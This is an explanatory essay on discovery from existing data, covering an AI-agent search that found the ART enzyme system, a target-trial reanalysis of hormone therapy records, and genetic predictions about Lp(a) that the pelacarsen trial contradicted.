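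*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Mythos 5 looked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, working for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them, and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

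The best-known find is a system that Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. One agent found it during a detour, when it was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The enzyme comes from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Beside its gene are a partner gene and between 3 and 21 copies of a sequence about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, but the genes that normally accompany CRISPR are absent.

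The team also found that an infected cell turns the repeats into separate short RNAs. In data other researchers had already published, these made up as much as 8 per cent of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something useless, so this is good evidence that the repeats have a function. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system is for. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) compares the find to the first sighting of CRISPR, as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. If the comparison holds, ART is now at roughly the stage CRISPR had reached in 1987, but researchers today have far better databases and laboratory methods.

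Lucas Harrington, a biologist whose criticism appears in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The answer can be surprising. The biotechnology news site GEN reports that Samuel Sternberg's laboratory found that another bacterial reverse transcriptase copies a short stretch of RNA over and over into one long piece of DNA when a virus attacks. The joined copies form a gene that does not exist in the bacterium's ordinary DNA. Its protein stops the cell from growing, which keeps the virus from spreading. A clever reader who guessed that the cell joins the copies could have checked whether they would form a gene, but there was little reason to guess this before the experiment.

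### Who found it first

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's finding matched his team's unpublished work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations.

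Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not read those conversations. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse the company of deliberately taking it. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human guidance and existing knowledge than Anthropic suggested. Four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

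If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same pattern independently. That would be good evidence that a careful reader could have found it, and Claude's main contribution would have been speed. If details of the Copenhagen work did reach the model, the search would be weak evidence of what AI can discover alone. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers already knew about these systems. An AI that checks only published papers will sometimes mistake what specialists have known for years for a new discovery, so claims about undiscovered knowledge in the archives are probably somewhat inflated.

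### Whether the finds will run out

A fixed archive contains a limited number of discoveries, and searchers tend to find the common and obvious ones first. Biologists had already described six types of CRISPR when the 2023 search of billions of proteins found a seventh. Any remaining types are presumably rarer.

A formula that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed gives a rough estimate of how much more sampling would reveal. If a collection contains *n* items, and *f*₁ of them belong to kinds seen exactly once, then

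probability that the next item is a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

For example, if 500 of 10,000 sequences belong to families with no other known member, the next sequence has about a 5 per cent chance of belonging to a new family. The chance falls as researchers keep sampling the same kinds of places, and can rise when they sample somewhere new, such as a deep-sea vent. The formula covers only kinds that a searcher can already recognise. Nobody has a comparable estimate for oddities like ART, which may have been in the database for years before anyone thought to look at the repeats.

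Archives are also growing quickly. Yoon and colleagues say that sequence databases now double every four years, so about half of their data is less than four years old. Even if a search today found everything in them, an equal amount of new data would have been added by 2030. Much of it will repeat the old data, so the number of discoveries will probably not double, but there is little sign that discoveries are about to stop.

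However, this growth consists of new data that laboratories and field expeditions must keep collecting. A reasoner confined to today's archive would eventually run out of discoveries to find in it. One machine can sequence billions of letters of DNA in a day, but a laboratory can still take years to find out what a single new system does.

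## Hormone therapy: reanalysing observational records against a trial

Researchers can also reanalyse old medical records. Judging from these records whether a treatment works is harder than learning from DNA sequences, because people choose treatments for reasons that may also affect their health. The best-known example is hormone therapy after menopause. Records on tens of thousands of women suggested that it protected the heart, but a large experiment then found that it did not. Other researchers later reanalysed some of the same records and came much closer to the experiment's result.

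### The nurses and the trial

The Nurses' Health Study began in 1976, when 121,700 American nurses aged 30 to 55 answered a questionnaire about their health and hormone use. Researchers have sent them a new questionnaire every two years since. The study is observational, meaning that the researchers record what people do but do not assign treatments. In 1985 they reported that women taking oestrogen had a third as many heart attacks as women who had never taken it (recounted in Taubes 2007).

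By 2000, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues had far more data. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* reported 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths among 70,533 women followed for up to 20 years. At a given age, current hormone users had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never used hormones. Users tended to be leaner and to smoke less, and adjusting for such differences raised the figure to 0.61. Adjusting for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise as well raised it only to 0.64, so hormones still appeared to prevent more than a third of cases. A protective effect was also biologically plausible, because oestrogen lowers LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries.

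The Women's Health Initiative tested this belief with a trial. From 1993 to 1998, 40 American clinics recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The trial randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily pill of oestrogen plus progestin, a second hormone that guards against womb cancer, and 8,102 to a placebo. The organisers planned to follow them for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2, because breast cancer had increased and the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

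*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for coronary heart disease, meaning that it occurred at a 29 per cent higher rate among women assigned to hormones. Using the final data, Manson, Hsia and colleagues revised the ratio to 1.24 in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (2003). The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.00 to 1.54. The absolute difference was small, with 39 cases a year per 10,000 women assigned to hormones and 33 per 10,000 among the others. The hazard ratio was highest in the first year, at 1.81.

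After a year, LDL cholesterol had fallen about 13 per cent further in the hormone group than in the placebo group. Cholesterol was a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of heart disease itself. The fall in LDL suggested that the hormones would reduce heart disease, but the hormone group had more of it than the placebo group.

A parallel trial gave oestrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. *Effects of Conjugated Equine Estrogen in Postmenopausal Women With Hysterectomy* (2004) reported a hazard ratio for heart disease of 0.91, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.12, so there was no clear benefit or harm.

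The nurses' records agreed closely with the trial on stroke. Grodstein and colleagues had found a 45 per cent higher risk among women taking the two hormones together, and the trial found 41 per cent. Anyone explaining the error about heart disease therefore also has to explain why the same records were so much more accurate about stroke.

### Confounding and long-term users

Researchers usually suspect confounding, which occurs when something influences both who takes a treatment and who falls ill. Suppose that a pill has no effect on the heart, and that 4 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers have a heart attack during a study. Of 1,000 women who take the pill, 100 smoke, so the group has 4 heart attacks among smokers and 9 among non-smokers. Of 1,000 women who don't take it, 400 smoke, so that group has 16 among smokers and 6 among non-smokers. The totals are 13 and 22, so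 the pill appears to cut the risk by 41 per cent even though it has no effect.

An analyst can correct this by comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, but only if somebody recorded who smoked. Randomisation works without that record because a coin toss is equally likely to put a smoker in either group. The same is true of every other trait, including those nobody has thought of.

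The comparison has another flaw, which would remain even if the two groups had started out identical. Grodstein and colleagues compared women already taking hormones with women who had never taken them. Many of the users had started years earlier, and the study excluded anyone who already had heart disease, so it left out women who had a heart attack soon after starting.

For example, suppose two groups each include 100 women with fragile arteries, and nobody else is at risk. Each of these women has a 20 per cent chance of a heart attack each year without a drug and an 80 per cent chance with it.

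| Year | Heart attacks with the drug | Heart attacks without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 0.25 |

A study that recruited healthy women at the start of the third year would seem to show that the drug prevents three quarters of heart attacks. The drug actually quadruples every fragile woman's yearly risk, but by then most of the fragile women taking it have already had heart attacks, so the study would exclude them. Epidemiologists call this prevalent-user bias, or depletion of susceptibles.

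The two-year gap between questionnaires made the problem worse, because the researchers counted a nurse as a non-user if she started hormones just after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next. Prentice considers this an important limitation in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, because the harm in the trial was concentrated in the first year or two. The gap may also help to explain the better result for stroke, if the extra strokes were spread more evenly over time.

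### Analysing the nurses' records like a trial

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, went back to the Nurses' Health Study, with several of its original researchers on the team. They imitated the design of the Women's Health Initiative as closely as they could:

1. They selected 34,575 nurses who resembled the women in the trial.
2. They treated each two-year interval as the start of a new small trial. A nurse could enter if she had no heart disease and had not recently used hormones.
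3. Nurses who began oestrogen plus progestin in that interval formed the treated group, and the others formed the untreated group. A nurse could be untreated in one small trial and treated in a later one.
4. They used the records more fully than before to estimate when each woman had started, so that early heart attacks counted against the hormones.
5. They kept each woman in her original group even if she later changed her mind. Trial analysts do the same and call it an intention-to-treat analysis.
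6. They adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, as a substitute for randomisation, and pooled the results of up to eight small trials per woman.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, first two years | 1.42 | 0.92–2.20 |
| Nurses, whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78–1.18 |
| Trial, first year | 1.81 | 1.09–3.01 |
| Trial, whole follow-up | 1.24 | 1.00–1.54 |

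The apparent protection disappeared. In *Target Trial Emulation*, a Harvard lecture, Mittleman (2026) contrasts the figure of 1.42 with the 0.68 from a 2006 analysis that compared current users with never-users in the same study. Both analyses adjusted for the same long list of traits, so Mittleman concludes that a missing confounder is unlikely to explain the original conflict with the trial.

The figure of 1.42 exaggerates the contrast because it covers only the first two years. The fairer figure to compare with 0.68 and the trial's 1.24 is 0.96, which covers the whole follow-up. On a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling a risk are changes of equal size, the reanalysis moved the estimate a little over half of the way from 0.68 to 1.24. Properly analysed, the nurses' records gave no good reason to expect protection, but they could not show that the pills were dangerous either, since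 both of the reanalysis's confidence intervals include 1.

Hernán and colleagues argue that two differences between the studies could explain most of the remaining gap in their results. The trial's participants were 63 years old on average, and many were long past menopause, whereas more of the nurses started hormones soon after it. The nurses were also followed for longer, which dilutes a harm that occurs early. The remaining gap could also be due to chance. Judging by the widths of the two intervals, a gap as large as the one between 0.96 and 1.24 would arise about 9 per cent of the time if the true effects were equal.

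Many women stop taking hormones, so the team also estimated the effect of keeping to the original choice. They gave extra weight to women who kept to their choice but resembled those who had switched. If only a third of women with a certain history kept to their choice, each who did would count three times. The hazard ratio for the first two years rose to 1.61, though the confidence interval still included 1. Prentice cautions that this method works only if researchers know and have measured the reasons women stop, and that such knowledge is limited.

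The researchers running the Women's Health Initiative had already found something similar in an observational study they ran alongside the trial. Once they allowed for the time since each woman had started hormones, the study's results for heart disease agreed closely with the trial's. For stroke, a gap of roughly 30 per cent remained, which Prentice takes as a sign of some leftover bias.

### The dispute about age

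Hernán and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.84 in women who started hormone therapy within ten years of menopause and 1.12 in those who started later. This fits the timing hypothesis, the idea that hormones help fairly healthy arteries but harm arteries that are already diseased. Hodis makes a similar case in *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008*, and reads the trials as showing potentially more risk than benefit for women who start after age 60 or more than ten years after menopause.

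However, the confidence interval for the early starters ran from 0.61 to 1.14, a range from large benefit to modest harm. The difference between early and late starters could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and Prentice notes that the trial did not show the same pattern. The commentary *Hormone therapy risks and benefits* rejects the hypothesis outright and holds that worldwide evidence shows no reduction in heart disease.

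More thought about these data is unlikely to settle the matter, because heart attacks are rare in women of the relevant age. Nurses aged 55 to 59 who had never used hormones had 174 major coronary events a year per 100,000 women. At that rate, a trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction would need to follow about 33,000 women for five years, twice as many women as the Women's Health Initiative enrolled in its trial of combined therapy.

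Regulators have acted without such a trial. On 10 November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to remove statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. It later approved the changes, after 29 companies submitted proposals. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA recommended keeping the womb cancer warning on oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body. It also wanted labels to suggest starting treatment for moderate to severe symptoms before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

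Officials went further and claimed that women who start early have less heart disease and live longer, as Pharmacy Times reported. Some health organisations urged caution, according to Consultant360. The case for changing the labels is stronger than the case for that claim, because it doesn't depend on hormones protecting the heart, which no large trial has shown. Women of 52 with severe hot flushes have a low risk of heart disease, so even a 24 per cent increase would add few cases, and the treatment relieves their symptoms.

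### Emulating other trials

Hernán's approach is now called target trial emulation. Researchers first write a protocol for the randomised trial they would like to run. It specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how to assign them, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcomes count, what effect to estimate and how to analyse the data. They then follow the protocol as closely as existing records allow. Eligibility, the choice of treatment and the start of follow-up must coincide, which prevents the error about long-term users.

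The method has had one large systematic test. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project whose main results appeared in *JAMA* in 2023, emulated 32 drug trials using three American databases of health insurance claims. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* reports that the team chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules seemed measurable from claims. The correlation between the emulated and real results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could emulate most closely with the data. The team made that split after seeing the results, so the higher figure may slightly overstate the agreement.

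A later analysis of 29 of these emulations traced much of the mismatch to three features of the trials:

- Some treatments began in hospital, and insurance claims do not show drugs given there.
- Some trials took patients off an existing drug when they joined, so the result mixed the effect of the new drug with the effect of stopping the old one. Doctors seldom do this in ordinary care.
- Some drugs work slowly, and patients outside trials often stop before the benefit appears.

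In each case the records described a different treatment from the one in the trial, or recorded only part of it. A cleverer analysis of the same claims could do little to correct this.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the emulation and trial results was only 0.58, though it reached 0.83 in the 62 emulations that followed their trial's design more closely. On average the emulations showed little bias in either direction, but in 17 per cent of pairs the two estimates differed by a factor of more than about 1.4. Some failures had obvious causes. For example, two studies used data in which 98.8 per cent of patients were men, compared with 66 per cent in the original trial.

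AI is beginning to take over the work of these studies. A hospital database can have hundreds of tables, and a program can run without errors even if it mixes up the date a doctor ordered a drug with the date the patient received it. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in which an AI agent turns a written protocol into code that selects and classifies patients. In tests on three complex artificial databases, it produced entirely correct groups in 95.1 per cent of attempts. An agent that had to search the same written guidance itself did so in 60.4 per cent, and an agent without the guidance never succeeded. On the largest database, an adapted version of a rival system wrote code that ran in 41 of 48 attempts but gave fully correct results in only one.

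The agent needed instructions that human analysts had compiled on how each database records data. The tests also measured whether it selected the right patients, not whether the final estimate of a drug's effect was correct. Such automation could make emulations much cheaper and reduce coding mistakes, but it doesn't change what the records contain.

### Causes that nobody recorded

If a hidden trait multiplies the risk of disease by *k*, and is present in a share *p*₁ of treated people and *p*₀ of untreated people, then

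apparent ratio = true ratio × [1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1)]

In the example of the useless pill, *k* is 4, *p*₁ is 0.1 and *p*₀ is 0.4, so the fraction is 1.3/2.2, or 0.59. Suppose instead that some unrecorded trait doubles the risk of heart disease and is present in 20 per cent of the nurses who started hormones and 50 per cent of those who did not. The fraction is then 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. A true ratio of 1.2, very near the trial's result, would appear in the records as 0.96, the ratio Hernán and colleagues found.

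The remaining gap may come from the women's ages, the length of follow-up, chance or a hidden trait, and an analyst cannot tell which from the nurses' records. Records on more nurses would not settle whether a hidden trait is responsible, because this is the identification problem again. An analyst can calculate how strong such a trait would have to be to explain the gap, and may be able to argue that one that strong is unlikely to exist, but that argument relies on knowledge from outside the dataset.

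Such traits are plausible for hormone therapy. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* points out that ideas about youth and femininity influence who takes hormones, and that these ideas may be associated with unmeasured differences in health. It also cites a study whose results came to resemble the trials' once the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status. In that case, researchers could record the missing cause, and better reasoning might have led them to do so.

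Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing two drugs for the same condition, since the people who take them are more alike than users and non-users. They can also look for natural experiments, such as inherited gene variants, which nobody chooses. Both methods need suitable data.

### Whether anyone would have believed it before the trial

The reanalysis appeared six years after the trial, so its authors knew the result they were trying to reproduce. They had to choose how long to follow the women and which ones to include, among other things, and analysts with the same dataset can reach quite different results by making different reasonable choices. Agreement with the trial is therefore weaker evidence for the method than a successful prediction would have been, although the reanalysis's main steps follow from logic and would have been just as sound in 1995.

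Most of the wider evidence has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues write that every emulation in their review came after its trial had been published, although *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* notes that RCT-DUPLICATE selected some trials that were still running. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had a public protocol or registration, so researchers may have left some failures unpublished. The review also cites an earlier comparison of 16 observational studies that were published before the corresponding trials. These studies made treatments look about 31 per cent better at preventing death than the trials later did. Most such studies used older designs, so modern emulations might do better, but the best way to find out is to publish many more emulations before the trial results are known.

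The history of the nurses' data suggests that the right analysis was hard to think of. By 2000, a trial in women who already had heart disease had found extra heart attacks in the first year of hormone use. Grodstein and colleagues therefore looked for early harm among healthy nurses. They found the opposite, a relative risk of 0.40 in women who had used hormones for less than a year, based on nine cases. They warned that their questionnaires, sent every two years, were poorly suited to the question, but still concluded that hormones appeared to protect the heart. Ray's *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials* argued for studying people from the day they start a drug. It was submitted in November 2002, four months after the Women's Health Initiative published its results.

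A better reasoner could probably have made that case a decade earlier and shown that the evidence for protection was weak. This would have been valuable, because about six million American women were taking the combined pills when the trial began. But Prentice doubts that anyone would have identified the early rise in heart disease without the trial, and the width of the intervals supports that doubt. Doctors in the mid-1990s would have had to weigh a new method that found no clear effect against favourable changes in cholesterol and many studies that found a large benefit. The reanalysis would have been most persuasive as an argument for running a randomised trial.

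## Lipoprotein(a): a genetic prediction tested by a seven-year trial

Because people don't choose their genes, researchers can sometimes use inherited variants to identify a cause that they couldn't identify from ordinary medical records. They used such variants to predict that lowering lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle in the blood, would prevent heart attacks. Cardiologists widely expected the prediction to be right, but in November 2026 the results of a seven-year trial showed no benefit.

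Lp(a) is a particle of LDL, the cholesterol carrier that statins reduce, with an extra protein, apolipoprotein(a), attached. The American College of Cardiology (2025) says this protein promotes fatty deposits in the arteries, inflammation and clotting, and estimates that genes determine 70 to 90 per cent of a person's Lp(a) level. About one person in five has a high level. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as those with the lowest, according to CNN's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026).

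### Inherited variants as a natural lottery

Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random. Whether a child inherits a variant that raises Lp(a) is therefore a matter of luck, much like the assignment of patients in a trial. Carriers should not smoke more or earn less than other people, and a heart attack cannot change the variants a person inherited. If carriers still have more heart attacks, Lp(a) may be the reason. This method is called Mendelian randomisation, and its basic calculation is a ratio:

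effect of Lp(a) on disease = (effect of the variant on disease) / (effect of the variant on Lp(a))

Suppose that a variant raises Lp(a) by 20 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and the odds of heart disease by 12 per cent. Each 10 mg/dL then raises the odds by about 6 per cent. The answer is valid only under three assumptions:

- The variant really does change the level of Lp(a), which researchers can check directly.
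- The variant has no link to other causes of the disease. Ancestry could create one. Lp(a) levels are highest in Black people, for example, so a study that mixed populations might blame Lp(a) for the effects of poverty or worse medical care.
- The variant affects the disease only through Lp(a). Researchers can look for other routes but can never rule them all out.

Lp(a) seemed to pass these tests. In 2009 Robert Clarke and colleagues studied two variants in LPA, the gene for apolipoprotein(a). People with one variant had about 1.5 times the usual odds of coronary disease, and those with two or more had about 2.6 times. The link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for Lp(a) levels, as expected if the variants cause harm through Lp(a). The same year, Pia Kamstrup and colleagues estimated from data on people in Copenhagen that an inherited doubling of Lp(a) raises the risk of a heart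 attack by 22 per cent.

Nearly all the strong variants for Lp(a) are in or around a single gene, which was a weakness in the evidence that more participants could not fix. If that gene also affected the arteries in some other way, all of its variants could be misleading in the same direction. By contrast, dozens of genes influence LDL in different ways, so researchers can check whether they all lead to the same conclusion.

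### Earlier predictions from genes

Mendelian randomisation had a good record in heart disease. PCSK9 is a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL from the blood. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported that Black Americans with a variant that disabled one copy of the PCSK9 gene had 28 per cent lower LDL and 88 per cent less coronary disease than those without it. Companies then developed drugs that block PCSK9. In a trial of 27,564 patients published in 2017, one of these, evolocumab, cut LDL by 59 per cent and major cardiovascular events by 15 per cent.

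The drug was beneficial, as the genetic evidence indicated, but its benefit was far smaller than the variant's, even though it lowered LDL about twice as much. Carriers have low LDL from birth, before fatty deposits form, whereas the typical patient in the trial already had diseased arteries and took the drug for about two years.

Genetic evidence also corrected a mistake about HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, so several companies developed drugs to raise it. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues found that people with a variant that raises HDL have just as many heart attacks as anyone else. A trial of one such drug, evacetrapib, began later that year. The drug more than doubled HDL levels but did not reduce heart attacks or strokes. Anyone who trusted the genetic analysis could have predicted this result years before the trial ended, so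 in this case analysis of existing data could have replaced an experiment.

A negative genetic result is easier to apply to a drug than a positive one. If a lifetime of high HDL does not protect the heart, raising it for a few years at 65 probably won't either. But lowering Lp(a) at 65 may be too late to help, even if a lifetime of low Lp(a) does protect the heart.

### How large a reduction patients would need

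In 2018 Stephen Burgess and colleagues tried to account for this gap between lifelong exposure and late treatment by using LDL as a guide. In their genetic data, Lp(a) that was 10 mg/dL lower throughout life was associated with 5.8 per cent less coronary disease, while the same difference in LDL was associated with 14.5 per cent less. On a logarithmic scale, LDL therefore has about 2.6 times the effect per mg/dL.

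Trials had already shown that lowering LDL by about 39 mg/dL for a few years prevents about 22 per cent of coronary events. Over a lifetime, the genetic figures imply a 45 per cent reduction, so treatment achieves roughly half of what inheritance does. Burgess's team assumed that the same would be true of Lp(a). To prevent 22 per cent of events, a drug would then have to lower Lp(a) by

2.6 × 39 ≈ 100 mg/dL

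Claudia Lamina and Florian Kronenberg repeated the calculation in 2019 and got only 66 mg/dL. They used different measurements of how much each variant changes Lp(a). The calculation divides by that change, so a smaller change makes each milligram look more harmful. Laboratories also measure Lp(a) in different ways, which makes studies hard to compare.

Stephen Nicholls, a lipid specialist at Monash University, gave a similar forecast in an interview published by The Hospitalist before the trial ended. He thought patients would need a reduction of at least 50 to 75 mg/dL and hoped this would prevent 15 to 20 per cent of major events, but added that nobody had tested it. The best evidence from treatment came from PCSK9 drugs, which lower Lp(a) by 25 to 30 per cent and seemed to help partly for that reason. But those drugs lower LDL far more, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came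 from lowering Lp(a).

### The results of Lp(a)HORIZON

The drug company Novartis tested the prediction with pelacarsen, a monthly injection that stops the liver from making apolipoprotein(a). The trial, Lp(a)HORIZON, enrolled 8,350 patients who had cardiovascular disease and an Lp(a) level of at least 70 mg/dL. They came from 42 countries, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). Half received pelacarsen and half a placebo, and neither patients nor investigators knew who got which. The trial counted cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, and urgent operations to reopen the heart's arteries.

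Novartis (2026) announced on 4 September that the drug had failed to reduce these events. Steven Nissen, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who led the trial, presented the full results on 7 November. The table combines figures from Gesund.at's *Pelacarsen senkt Lp(a), verhindert aber keine Herz-Kreislauf-Ereignisse* (2026) and DocCheck's *Lipoprotein(a)* (2026).

| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
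| Median Lp(a) after 12 months (nmol/L) | 64.4 | 233.4 |
| Fall in Lp(a) | 78.4% | 3.2% |
| Patients with a cardiovascular event | 12.3% | 12.1% |

Over a median follow-up of 4.7 years, the hazard ratio was 1.02 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15), so the data are compatible with anything from a 10 per cent reduction in risk to a 15 per cent increase. Patients who started with lipoprotein(a) levels of at least 90 mg/dL did no better. Nissen told CNN, "It wasn't a near miss," and CNN reported that Novartis had abandoned the drug.

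The result contradicts the genetic forecasts as well as the general hope. Median Lp(a) was about 170 nmol/L lower with pelacarsen than with the placebo. There is no exact conversion between the two units, but this is roughly 70 to 85 mg/dL. By the two genetic calculations, such a fall should have prevented between 16 and 27 per cent of coronary events. Even the most pessimistic end of Burgess's range of uncertainty implies about 12 per cent, slightly more than the trial's interval allows. (The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasts, because the trial also counted strokes and other cardiovascular deaths.)

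The result is more than a thousand times as probable if pelacarsen does nothing as if it prevents 20 per cent of events. By Bayes' rule, a cardiologist who started with odds of nine to one in favour of a 20 per cent benefit over no benefit should now hold odds of more than a hundred to one in favour of no benefit.

### Surrogate endpoints

Lp(a) level was a surrogate endpoint, and surrogates are attractive because trials that use them need so little data. In 2020 Sotirios Tsimikas and colleagues showed in a trial with only 286 patients that pelacarsen lowers Lp(a) by up to 80 per cent. Far fewer patients would have been enough to detect the average effect. If patients' changes in Lp(a) vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a handful in each group is enough to detect a difference of 75 points. Testing whether the drug reduced heart attacks took 8,350 people and seven years.

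A surrogate is reliable if changing it changes the outcome by a predictable amount and the drug has no other important effects. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. In a trial, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Of the 755 treated patients, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

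LDL is a much better surrogate, and regulators accept it when they approve some drugs. They can trust it because dozens of earlier trials measured both LDL and heart attacks, and those trials now save work on each new LDL drug. No such trials existed for Lp(a), and genetic studies could not fully take their place. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, genetics cannot establish whether lowering Lp(a) with a drug "decades into established disease" would prevent events.

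### Why the trial took so long

Lp(a)HORIZON was an event-driven trial, which means that it was due to end when enough patients had had a heart attack or another of the listed events, rather than on a fixed date. Patients who stay well add very little to the comparison, so the precision depends on the number of events. With two groups of equal size and *d* events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about

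SE = 2 / √*d*

About 1,020 patients in the trial had an event, which gives a standard error of 0.063 on the log scale. The resulting 95% confidence interval around 1.02 is 0.90 to 1.15, the same as the published one.

To plan such a trial, statisticians choose how large an effect they want to be able to detect. The effect must usually be large enough to stand out from chance, which leads to the formula

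*d* = 4(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (ln HR)²

Here HR is the true hazard ratio. For the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, *z*₂ is 1.28, so the numerator is about 42. The last column of the table assumes 8,350 patients who all join on the same day, have events at the rate seen in Lp(a)HORIZON, and benefit from the drug immediately.

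| True hazard ratio | Events needed | Years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,784 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 844 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 331 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 0.5 |

The trial began in December 2019, and its entry in the American trial registry, *Assessing the Impact of Lipoprotein (a) Lowering With Pelacarsen*, gives June 2026 as the completion date. Novartis originally expected results in 2025. It postponed them to the first half of 2026 because of the rate at which patients were having events, as TipRanks' *Ionis 'remains confident in pelacarsen' after Novartis update on Phase 3 timing* reported. The company could see the total number of events but not how many had occurred in each group. A low total is more likely to reflect how unusually well treated the patients were than an effect of the drug. Their average LDL was only 65 mg/dL, and 95 per cent of them took statins.

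Better analysis could not have avoided the wait. A cleverer statistician could have planned the trial with higher-risk patients, who would have had cardiovascular events sooner. But once the trial was under way, the information did not exist until those events occurred.

### Why lowering Lp(a) may have failed

Cardiologists have suggested several explanations. Satija reports in *Novartis cholesterol setback tests hopes for emerging heart disease drugs* that some analysts think pelacarsen did not lower Lp(a) enough. Two rival drugs, Amgen's olpasiran and Eli Lilly's lepodisiran, lower it by more than 90 per cent. From a starting level of 236 nmol/L, a 95 per cent reduction removes 224 nmol/L, which is only about a fifth more than the 184 nmol/L or so that pelacarsen removes at most, with a 78 per cent reduction. If each unit removed has the same effect, the Lp(a)HORIZON results are consistent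 with the rival drugs reducing events by about 12 per cent at best. They could do much better only if the benefit begins below an Lp(a) level that pelacarsen did not reach.

Treatment may also have started too late or ended too soon, as Roger Blumenthal, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University, suggested in NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026). This fits the genetic evidence, since carriers of protective variants have low Lp(a) all their lives. But lowering LDL helps patients with advanced disease within a few years, so for this explanation to hold, Lp(a) would have to work differently, perhaps by starting deposits in the arteries rather than enlarging them. Several experts suggested to NPR that Lp(a) might matter less in people whose LDL and blood pressure are already under control. That is possible, but 12 per cent of these patients still had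 an event, so there was plenty of risk left to reduce.

Another possibility is that Lp(a) is only a marker for something else that causes heart attacks. In that case the third assumption of Mendelian randomisation has failed, and the LPA gene harms the arteries by some route that pelacarsen does not affect. This would be surprising, given how closely risk followed the level of Lp(a) in Clarke's study, but studies of a single gene are bad at detecting this kind of error.

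Finally, pelacarsen itself may have some harmful effect that cancels the benefit. About 21 per cent of the patients taking it stopped early, but this cannot explain the result. Even if all of them had stopped on the first day, a true hazard ratio of 0.8 would have appeared as about 0.84, well outside the trial's interval.

Trials now under way can distinguish between some of these explanations. Lilly's trial of lepodisiran, ACCLAIM-Lp(a), began in March 2024 and should end around March 2029. *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)* (Blaha, 2026) reports that the trial aims to enrol about 12,500 people and record 1,276 events. That number of events gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 17 per cent reduction, according to the formula. Some participants have heart disease, while others are at least 55 and at high risk of a first event.

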